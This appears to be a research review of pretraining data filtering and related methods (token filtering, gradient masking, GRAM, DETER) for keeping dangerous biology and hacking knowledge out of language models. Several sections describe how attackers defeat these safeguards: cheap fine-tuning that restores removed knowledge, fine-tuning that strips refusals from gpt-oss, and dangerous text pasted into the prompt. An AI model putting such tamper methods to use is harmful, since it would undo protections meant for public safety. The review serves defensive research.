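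Nobody knows how many leftover documents are too many. The 20,000 in the example are nearly as many as the 24,453 papers that O'Brien and colleagues later used to attack their own models. A model would probably learn much less from 20,000 documents scattered among 400 million others than from concentrated training on such papers, but it would learn something. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that even an inaccurate classifier can be highly effective if the developer lowers the threshold and has enough computing power for pretraining.

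### What filtering did to the models in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and worked examples. One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, and even the most compute-intensive version added only 0.83% to the computation.

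The researchers compared several filters. The "strong" filter deleted every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents, or about 34 million. The "weak" filter treated the web documents the same way but used the second classifier in the final phase, so it deleted about half as many documents in that phase.

They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public quiz with four possible answers to each question. One question asks which viruses are good at carrying genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The quiz tests harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, as a proxy for it, so that researchers can publish their work safely.

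Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the quiz, which would have distorted the results, so the researchers gave three other language models the answers without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three got right. They also made a completion version, which checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it the answers side by side.

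| Training data | Multiple choice | Completion | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Second classifier used in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | – |

In the completion version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. In the multiple-choice version, the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Part of the remaining lead may come from ruling out wrong answers, which requires only general biology, but the test cannot confirm this.

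Filtering did little damage to scores on the general tests, which cover school and professional subjects, everyday physical reasoning and understanding of short texts. The strong filter lowered the score on the test of academic subjects by 1.7 points. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test of finishing passages, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 100,000 harmless exam documents. Both improved by about two points on the biology quiz. Because the gap between them stayed the same, unfamiliarity with the format cannot explain it.

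Even the unfiltered model was weak. The researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the full quiz, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 72%. The models also worked only with text and were not trained as chatbots. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how a filter would affect a model that can plan laboratory work or interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

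### How the filtered models held up under attack

The main attack was to fine-tune the filtered models on the papers that experts had marked as relevant. These included the papers behind the quiz questions, which made the attack severe. It ran for 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. By contrast, Casper and colleagues report that even the best safeguards added after training fail within several hundred steps when independent testers attack them.

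But 10,000 steps takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the safeguard costs under $100 if the attacker already has suitable documents. The protection therefore depends on how hard those documents are to collect.

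O'Brien and colleagues point out that the quiz and its document collection cost more than $200,000 to make, and they did not release the documents they had filtered out. When they attacked with 80,000 of those documents instead of the experts' papers, the models recovered less, so careful selection matters. But the experts' papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and a trained biologist would know what to look for, so filtering is a bigger obstacle to a novice than to an expert. A stronger attack than the ones they tried might also succeed sooner.

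The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best existing methods for suppressing knowledge after training. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when a text touches on the forbidden subject. Before any fine-tuning, the two methods were about equally good. Circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions and held up better when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers. Filtering did better on completion questions and held up better against strings of characters that a computer had optimised to extract correct answers. Combining the two gave the best protection overall.

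To measure how well the filtered models could use dangerous information in the prompt, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models scored close to guessing. With the right summary in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented this, but fine-tuning the model removed the protection. No combination of defences held when the model was both fine-tuned and given a text in the prompt.

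In 2025 the researchers argued that this weakness might not matter much, because a person with a search tool could look up the same information without the model. That argument is weaker now, because an AI agent can search for papers, read dozens of them and combine their findings, which is much more than a novice could do with a search engine.

Two other experiments failed. In the first, the researchers tried to strengthen the filter by having Claude rewrite the relevant papers with false information and mixing the results into the last phase of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the models' quiz scores often went up. They suspect the false papers still taught the models the vocabulary of biology, which helped them guess.

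The second experiment compared two small models from another research team, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. An attack that put examples of harmful answers in the prompt succeeded more often against the filtered model, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.67. Fine-tuning attacks worked about equally well on both. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which requires no special facts. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it is still a hypothesis.

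### Anthropic's "33%" reduction

Anthropic's experiment, published the same month, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Chen and colleagues reported that filtering reduced their model's accuracy on dangerous questions by 33%. The actual score fell 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% without the filter to 30.8% with it.

The larger figure, 33%, comes from first subtracting the 25% a model would score by guessing, since each question had four possible answers. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level and the filtered one 5.8, so the filter removed 2.9 of 8.7 points, or one third. This is a fair way to measure lost knowledge, but a reader who sees only "33%" may think the scores fell by much more than 2.9 points.

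Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the true reduction is probably between 22% and 44%. By the same measure, the reduction from the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* was 42% on the full biology quiz, 50% on the cleaned multiple-choice version and 84% on the completion version. The two studies therefore differ less than their headline results suggest, and much of the apparent difference comes from the choice of test.

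Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, computer code or prose. Mathematics results varied with the threshold but showed no clear trend. But the unfiltered model did little better than guessing on dangerous knowledge, so it had little to lose. The researchers describe the model only as medium-sized, and they did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. The experiment is mainly evidence that a company can add such a filter to its normal process without obvious damage.

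### Larger models and partial filters

These language models were all small, so developers need to know whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to prevent them from learning about medicine, a harmless stand-in for weapons. Their largest model trained on filtered documents predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one thirtieth of the computing power. This gap grew with model size and was far larger when they removed single tokens instead of whole documents.

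Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. As the models grew, their predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved only 36% as much as those of unfiltered models, while their predictions for other proteins improved just as much. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, for at most about $80 even with the largest model.

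These trends are encouraging, but they come from models much smaller than today's leading ones. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The 20,000 documents left over in the earlier example might be enough for a larger model to learn the dangerous material.

The best-known attempt at a larger scale was disappointing. OpenAI reused an older filter for weapons-related material when training its open-weight model gpt-oss, and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models did about equally well on both general and biology tests, so the cut had no visible effect.

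This is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. Halving a dataset still leaves the model the other half to learn from, as a classifier with 50% recall would. And o4-mini is a different model, not an unfiltered version of the same one, so other differences between the two could have hidden an effect. The result does show that a developer cannot assume a filter has worked just because it removed a lot of text.

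### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) sorts existing safeguards by whether they modify the model's outputs, its weights or its training data. This difference explains most of the results above.

Refusal training changes a model's outputs but leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights. Wallace and colleagues showed how easily someone who has the weights can undo this training. They trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability.

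Unlearning methods, such as circuit breaking, change a finished model's weights to make it forget. The evidence suggests that they mostly hide the knowledge rather than remove it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection from circuit breaking quickly collapsed. General articles could hardly have taught the models specialised virology from scratch, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The filtered models did not improve at all after the same training, which is probably the clearest evidence that they had never learned the material.

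| | Refusal training | Unlearning | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer changes | The model's answers | The weights of a finished model | The documents the model learns from |
| Where the knowledge is afterwards | In the weights | Still largely in the weights, but suppressed | Mostly absent |
| How others can restore the ability | Reword the request, or fine-tune briefly | Fine-tune for dozens to hundreds of steps, sometimes on harmless text | Fine-tune for thousands of steps on relevant documents |
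| Dangerous text in the prompt | The model may refuse to use it | Circuit breaking can prevent its use | Little protection |

Developers also have to decide on a filter earlier than on refusal training. Refusal training can wait until the model is finished, and the developer of a closed model can adjust it every week. A filter has to be ready before pretraining begins, perhaps months before anyone knows what the model can do. Filtering out too little is also harder to correct than filtering out too much, which is another argument for a low threshold. A developer can teach the model missing material later, and the recovery that Maiwald and colleagues measured suggests that this would take few resources. If dangerous material got through the filter, the developer has to choose between repeating pretraining and relying on the weaker methods.

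The developer of a closed model can even benefit from a filtered model's ability to understand what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version connected to a library of the missing documents, while everyone else gets the same model without the library. The developer would then need to train only one model, and could withdraw a user's access to the library at any time. This would not work with open weights, because anyone could connect the model to their own library.

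## Removing knowledge more precisely

A document filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* keeps or deletes whole documents, but useful and dangerous passages often appear in the same document. A long review of vaccine research may contain one paragraph on how a virus evades the immune system, and the filter can only remove that paragraph by discarding the whole review. If the filter keeps the review, the model may learn more from the paragraph than one would expect from its length. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from short French phrases scattered through its English training documents.

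The other weakness is that the filter mislabels some text, and the model learns from whatever the filter misses. Four newer methods are meant to fix one or both weaknesses. Token-level filtering removes words and phrases instead of whole documents. Selective gradient masking and GRAM let the model train on the sensitive text, but steer what it learns into parts of the model that the developer can delete. DETER keeps the document filter and adds training that pushes the model away from the filtered subject.

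The studies of these methods measure knowledge mainly by a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token of a text. A model that knows some medicine predicts medical articles better than one that doesn't. Raw loss figures are hard to interpret, so most of the studies convert them into computing power by estimating how much training an unfiltered model would need to predict the same text equally well. A result of 10% means the model predicts that text only as well as an unfiltered model does after a tenth of its training. This measure is convenient, but predicting virology papers well is quite different from helping a person in a laboratory.

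### Token-level filtering

Rathi and Radford first needed examples with a label on every token, which are rare. They made them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal signals into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme. One feature responded to health in general and another to research on a single drug. Claude described each feature and picked out the medical ones, 600 of which passed a quality check. Rathi and Radford labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

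Running this procedure on an entire training set would cost too much, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier reads each text in both directions, because "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term depending on the words around it. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-Large, the larger general-purpose model that O'Brien and colleagues had used to sort documents.

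The developer can then either mask the flagged tokens or remove them. The model still reads masked tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal replaces the tokens with a neutral placeholder, so the model never sees them. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in the sentences.

The researchers chose to remove medical knowledge because their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities worth measuring. Medicine works as a stand-in because even a small model can learn some of it, exam questions already exist to test it, and it is closely related to biology, which the filter should leave alone. A method that can separate medicine from biology has some chance of separating weapons-related virology from the rest of virology, though that boundary is probably harder to draw.

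For the same loss of medical knowledge, the token filter removed less knowledge of biology than the document filter. The largest filtered model did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, while its scores in subjects unrelated to medicine stayed about the same. Its answers to common health questions scored about a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model's. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

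With token removal, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With the document filter, the fraction was 1/30. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a 7,000-fold difference in computing power does not make the model 7,000 times worse at medicine. If every doubling of computing power cut the loss by 3%, for example, 13 doublings would multiply the computing power by about 8,000 but cut the loss by only a third.

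The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than it looks, and "thousands of times" is a safer reading. Under the usual rule for balancing model size against data, a 7,000th of the computing power corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million, so the researchers seem to have extended a trend line beyond the models they trained.

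Rathi and Radford also tested how hard it is for an attacker to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned their models on medical papers and counted how many tokens it took to match the unfiltered model. They compared the filters with RMU, a common unlearning method that works much like circuit breaking. At the largest size, document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, and token removal required 13 times as many. Token removal therefore required roughly nine times as many tokens as document filtering, which is a useful gain but much smaller than the headline figure of 7,000 times as much computing power suggests.

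Wrong labels remain a serious problem. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the filter's threshold can compensate for these errors. Good labels may also be easier to get than the elaborate procedure above implies. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than one trained on labels for single tokens. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's faulty labels also became more accurate than those labels, while document classifiers did not.

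One objection to filtering is that a model has to know something about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

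The researchers think that refusal only requires the model to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. This fits their finding that the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse everything in the missing area, but would struggle to give it different rules for different parts of that area.

### Selective gradient masking

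Token-level filtering still depends on finding the sensitive text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let the model train on that text but control where the model stores the knowledge. After a model processes a batch of text, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Ordinary training changes all the weights, but their method, selective gradient masking, cancels some of the changes depending on what the text is about.

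Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the subject to be removed. In the main experiment, this part consisted of one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to each other, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units, which process each token further. If the subject is biology, training follows this rule:

| Label on the text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
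|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently not biology | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| No label | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model has already trained on ordinary text with those weights switched off, so deleting them does little harm to its other abilities.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. They withheld the labels from 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model,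 whereas a document filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through.

This probably happens because specialisation reinforces itself. Training on the labelled stories makes the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, so the model also relies heavily on them for unlabelled Spanish. The training algorithm mostly changes the weights that contributed to a prediction, so new Spanish knowledge tends to collect in the same weights. Measurements of the gradients support this explanation. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although all of these models are very small.

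*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that training with a variant of this method also reduces the overlap between the model's internal signals for the chosen subject and its signals for everything else.

Spanish and English are easy to tell apart, so Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model they trained on Wikipedia. They used the topic labels Wikipedia's software assigns to articles, and compared their method with two document filters. The weak filter deleted only biology articles, and the strict filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

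After the deletion, the model predicted biology articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the compute. The filtered models did as well as one trained with 4% to 5%. In neighbouring subjects, selective gradient masking set the model back by 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. It also set the model back by about 5% in general knowledge, whereas the filtered models improved slightly because they used the freed training time on other articles. The researchers argue that their method removes more biology knowledge for any given loss elsewhere. This holds in their results, but a developer who mainly wants to protect medical knowledge might still prefer the weak filter.

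The method made the knowledge about as hard to restore as filtering does. Fine-tuning took 92 million biology tokens to bring the model back to the unfiltered model's level, the same number as after the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million after the weak one. After RMU, it took only 13 million.

The evidence suggests that gradient routing and related methods work better than filtering pretraining data when labels are poor. With perfect labels, selective gradient masking can at best match a filter, and it needs more computing power to do so. The title of the online article *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* is therefore too broad.

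### GRAM and the sixteen versions of one model

Selective gradient masking was designed to remove knowledge of one subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off separately, using a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). AE Studio, a software company, did the research with Anthropic.

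GRAM adds a few groups of extra units to every layer of an ordinary model. Each group is a module for one sensitive subject, and the rest of the model is the core. The core and the virology module make predictions on virology text together, and the module learns from every batch while the core learns from only some. The core learns from every batch of general text, and the developer's software occasionally switches on a random module as well, so that the core learns to work with or without one. Deleting a module after training removes most of what the model learned specifically about that subject.

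The most important setting is how often the core may learn from sensitive text. If it never does, the knowledge stays well isolated, but the model makes poorer use of what the subjects have in common. Roland and colleagues varied this setting in a small model trained on children's stories, with story topics such as alien encounters as the "sensitive" subjects. As they moved from never to always, the model's performance on topics it was supposed to keep rose from 0.88 to 1.04, where 1 is the level of an ordinary model at the end of training. But performance on the deleted topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. In their main experiment, they let the core learn from half of the sensitive batches.

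The stories also show the effect of deletion. The researchers gave the model an opening in which a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. Without it, the story still made sense, but Samuel looked out and saw tiny robots working in the fields instead of an alien.

Each module can be switched on or off independently, so four modules give 2⁴, or 16, possible versions of the model. To get the same 16 versions by filtering, a developer would have to train 16 separate models. The main results cover five of the 16 versions, one with every module off and four with a single module on. The researchers also switched on all four modules at once, which had never happened during training, and virology performance stayed the same. The remaining combinations would therefore probably work too.

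A more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each made up about 0.25% of the training text. Deleting a subject's module worked about as well as never training on that subject, and general performance stayed close to that of the unfiltered model.

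The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each deleted subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. But the attack was small, using only about 1.3% as much text as the original training set contained on each subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more.

Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative: training the core on filtered text, freezing it, and then training a small add-on for each subject. With complete labels, this did about as well as GRAM. GRAM had an advantage when several subjects were switched on at once, and a larger one when labels were missing. With only half of the text labelled, a model with its GRAM modules deleted performed on the sensitive subjects like an ordinary model after 60% of its training. For both filtering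 and the add-ons, the equivalent figure was 85%. But the researchers chose the unlabelled half at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document, such as those that discuss a dangerous method in unusual words. They list this as an open question.

The 60% of knowledge that remained isn't comparable to the 1% that selective gradient masking left, because the studies used different texts and different ways of converting loss into computing power. Deletion may leave this much because, as Roland and colleagues suggest, a small model's progress on any subject comes largely from learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. If they are right, deletion removes only the part that is specific to the subject, and that part grows as models get larger.

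Their scaling experiment fits this explanation. They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. At every size, GRAM closely matched a filtered model, and its gap to the unfiltered model on deleted subjects widened as the models grew. Fine-tuning also recovered less of this gap in larger models, but the attack stayed the same size while the training sets grew about a hundredfold. The results for the two largest sizes each come from a single training run. Although the relative gap widens, a large model with its virology module deleted still predicts virology better in absolute terms than a small one does.

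Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that GRAM has not been used in any Claude model and that the company is "not sure it ever will be." It lists as one limitation that GRAM has not been tested at the scale of leading models. Nobody yet knows how the modules would be affected by post-training, which changes weights throughout the network and could blur the separation that pretraining created.

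### DETER

Filtering withholds information about a subject but doesn't otherwise discourage the model from learning it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether a developer could also use the deleted documents as negative examples. They trained models to avoid medicine, the same subject Rathi and Radford chose.

Their procedure first filters out the most medical documents, up to 20% of all the text, and sets aside the most medical quarter of these as the suppression set. The model then trains normally on the remaining text, but after every 50 steps it takes one suppression step, which changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. This reversal of ordinary training is called gradient ascent. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six more elaborate ways of suppressing the subject in a small model, and gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and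 lost general ability.

Training algorithms keep a running record of recent changes to the model and use it to decide the next one. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the finished model appeared to have very little medical knowledge, less than with separate records, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The model trained with separate records was at least as hard to retrain, and sharing a record did far more damage to knowledge of biology. A developer who tested the models only before fine-tuning would therefore have chosen the worse version.

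The main test measures how many tokens of medical papers an attacker must train each model on to bring its loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token-level filtering | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
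| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage over filtering grew with each increase in model size, and general ability fell little. Biology performance fell somewhat more than with document filtering alone, but at the largest size it fell less than with token-level filtering.

Even with this twentyfold increase, an attacker needs little text. If a scientific paper contains about 10,000 tokens, the attacker would need the equivalent of some 200 papers instead of 10. The main attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 146 times as many as it took to undo DETER. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their attacks defeated every method they tested within the attack budget.

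The result also depends on what the attacker wants to restore. On medical questions, the suppressed model scored below the document-filtered one throughout the attack, but by the end it scored no lower than the token-filtered one. If the attacker wants correct answers more than fluent medical prose, DETER's advantage over token-level filtering may be temporary. The two methods could be combined, since suppression works on top of any filter, but nobody has published a test of that.

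DETER probably tolerates wrong labels less well than the methods with removable parts. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it, and suppression helps only as far as its effect spreads beyond the suppression set. If the classifier wrongly puts a harmless document in that set, the model loses that document as training data and also trains against its contents. Glarou and Jaggi didn't measure how much either kind of error matters.

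### How the methods compare

The studies used different subjects, texts and attacks, so their raw numbers can't be compared directly. For example, undoing an ordinary document filter took about 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment and 85 million in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. The table therefore compares each method's tamper resistance with that of document filtering in the same study.

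| | Token-level filtering | Selective gradient masking | GRAM | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Single words and phrases | Labels on whole documents; some damage to neighbouring subjects | Labels on whole documents; several subjects separately | Labels on whole documents; moderate damage to neighbouring subjects |
| Tolerance of wrong labels | Low, unless the developer filters more aggressively | High for missed documents | High when half the labels are missing at random | Not measured, probably low |
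| Tamper resistance compared with document filtering | 2 to 9 times | About equal | About equal, against a small attack | 3 to 20 times, rising with size |
| Main cost | A classifier that labels every token | About 5% of training compute | Extra units in every layer and a more complicated training process | A 20% cut in the data and one extra training step in 50 |
| Largest model tested | 1.8 billion parameters | 254 million | 5 billion | 1 billion |

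The range for token-level filtering is wide because two studies got different results. Rathi and Radford's results imply a factor of about nine at 1.8 billion parameters, while Glarou and Jaggi measured a factor of about two at 1 billion. Model size and filter settings may each explain part of the difference, but a developer should plan with the lower figure until somebody repeats the comparison.

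The choice also depends on how the developer will release the model. A developer who publishes the weights most needs tamper resistance, which favours token-level filtering or DETER. If the weights stay private, the developer can block hostile fine-tuning in other ways, and gains more from a method that still works when some data is mislabelled and that supports several versions of the model. The evidence is preliminary in both cases, because all four methods have been tested only on models far smaller than today's leading ones, and mostly on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

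### A fuller model for vetted users

Many developers now control access to whole models. An approved customer gets the strongest one, and everyone else gets a weaker one or the same one with more refusals. Removable modules would let a developer control access to one subject at a time. The public would use a version without any of the sensitive modules. A vetted biosecurity laboratory would use the same model with only the virology module on, because it doesn't need the ones for cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Both would get the same help with writing, mathematics and ordinary programming.

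For a closed model, this could considerably strengthen existing safeguards, because rewording a request cannot bring out knowledge that the public version lacks. But as with any filtered model, a user could still paste a dangerous paper into the prompt.

A developer could also publish the weights of the reduced version and offer the full one only through its own service. It would have to delete the modules before publication, since a module that is only switched off would be easy to switch on again. The published model would then resist fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one. The full version would need strong protection against theft, because anyone who stole its weights would get every module.

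The scheme is worthwhile only if the fuller version is good at the subject. In the standard version of selective gradient masking, the model was poor at biology even before the deletion, matching an ordinary model trained with only 15% of the compute, because the reserved part was too small and too isolated to learn the subject well. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged that part and relaxed the masking, the figure rose to 70%, but the model also kept more biology after the deletion, equivalent to 12% of the compute instead of 1%. GRAM worked better, performing close to the unfiltered level on a subject when the module for it was on.

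Filtering can also support two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train a filtered model for the public, then continue training a copy on the filtered-out material for trusted users. They found that most of a filter's effect arises early in training, which suggests that the developer could add the material later at a reasonable cost. This approach is simpler than GRAM and may be enough for a developer with one sensitive subject. With four subjects and customers who need different combinations, training, storing and running all the copies would soon become a burden.

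GRAM would not remove all of that burden. Each of the 16 versions could behave a little differently, so a careful developer would have to test every version it offered. As with a filter, the developer would also have to choose the subjects before pretraining.

The hardest problem is that some dual-use abilities might, as Anthropic warns, be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, draws on the same understanding as writing the program well, so a developer might have to choose between a module that removes too little and one that also removes useful programming skill. Virology is a more promising candidate than hacking because it has a specialised vocabulary and literature.

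## Where data filtering falls short

Filtering works best when the material a developer wants to remove appears in a limited number of documents, as much of virology does. Material about hacking is mostly spread more widely, and so is the material that influences a model's general conduct, such as whether it insults people or deceives its developers. The evidence on filtering in both areas is less favourable than the results of the biology experiments.

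### Facts and skills

For filtering purposes, a fact is something a model can hardly know without having read it. A model that understands chemistry can guess but cannot know how an unpublished experiment turned out. If a few thousand documents contain the answer, a developer can remove the fact by deleting them.

A model can acquire a skill by practising related tasks. To find a flaw in a program, a person reads the code, works out what the programmer assumed about the input, and looks for an input that breaks the assumption. Programmers do much the same when they debug their own work. Even if a developer deleted every document that mentions hacking, the model would still practise most of these steps on ordinary code.

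A rough test for filtering is whether a capable person from a neighbouring field could work out the removed information, given time but no reference material. A good programmer who had never studied security would find some software flaws, but a good doctor could not work out a virus's genetic sequence by reasoning alone.

Most dangerous abilities combine facts and skills. Hacking includes facts, such as which protections a particular operating system uses, and laboratory biology includes skills, such as diagnosing why a dish of cells has died. A filter therefore tends to remove only part of an ability, and the developer needs to know how large that part is. Its size may also change as models improve. In the small-model experiments on medicine and viral proteins, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size. For skills, the gap would probably narrow, because a model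 with better general ability has less need of specialised documents, but this has not yet been shown.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most informative public case of filtering out a skill comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but the security tasks seem to weaken that conclusion.

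Moonshot then removed the security material and kept the general coding tasks. According to Maier, it did this in reinforcement learning and in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers use a smaller amount of better data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the removal as covering the "training corpus" and the reinforcement-learning environments, which could be misread to mean that Moonshot filtered the data before pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company had released in July, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

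To measure the effect, Moonshot used an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to find a way to run arbitrary code on the target. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) adds in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had solved 33.3%.

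The new training raised the score by 47.7 points, compared with 57.2 points without the removal, so the filter prevented about a sixth of the improvement. Some of the remaining gain may come from security material that the filter missed. More likely, most of it came about because Moonshot trained the model much harder on programming and on long tasks in general, and this also made it better at hacking.

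The drop of 9.5 points may understate the filter's effect, because a model that already solves nine tasks in ten has little room to improve. The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker can partly make up for this by trying again. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the unfiltered version would succeed on 54% of single attempts and the released model on 43%. The released model would need four or five attempts per task to match the unfiltered version's results with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some would stay unsolved however often the attacker tried, but on the others the filter mainly makes the attacker use a little more computing power.

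Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot check how hard the tasks are, but there is some reason to think they are fairly easy. British and American government testers examined K3 in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives its score on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, which is close to its 33.3% on Moonshot's test only by coincidence, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and Moonshot's test requires full control. K3 gained full control on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of ExploitBench's 41, where the most capable models did so on about 20. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on Moonshot's test therefore doesn't mean that it could exploit 81% of recent flaws in well-defended software.

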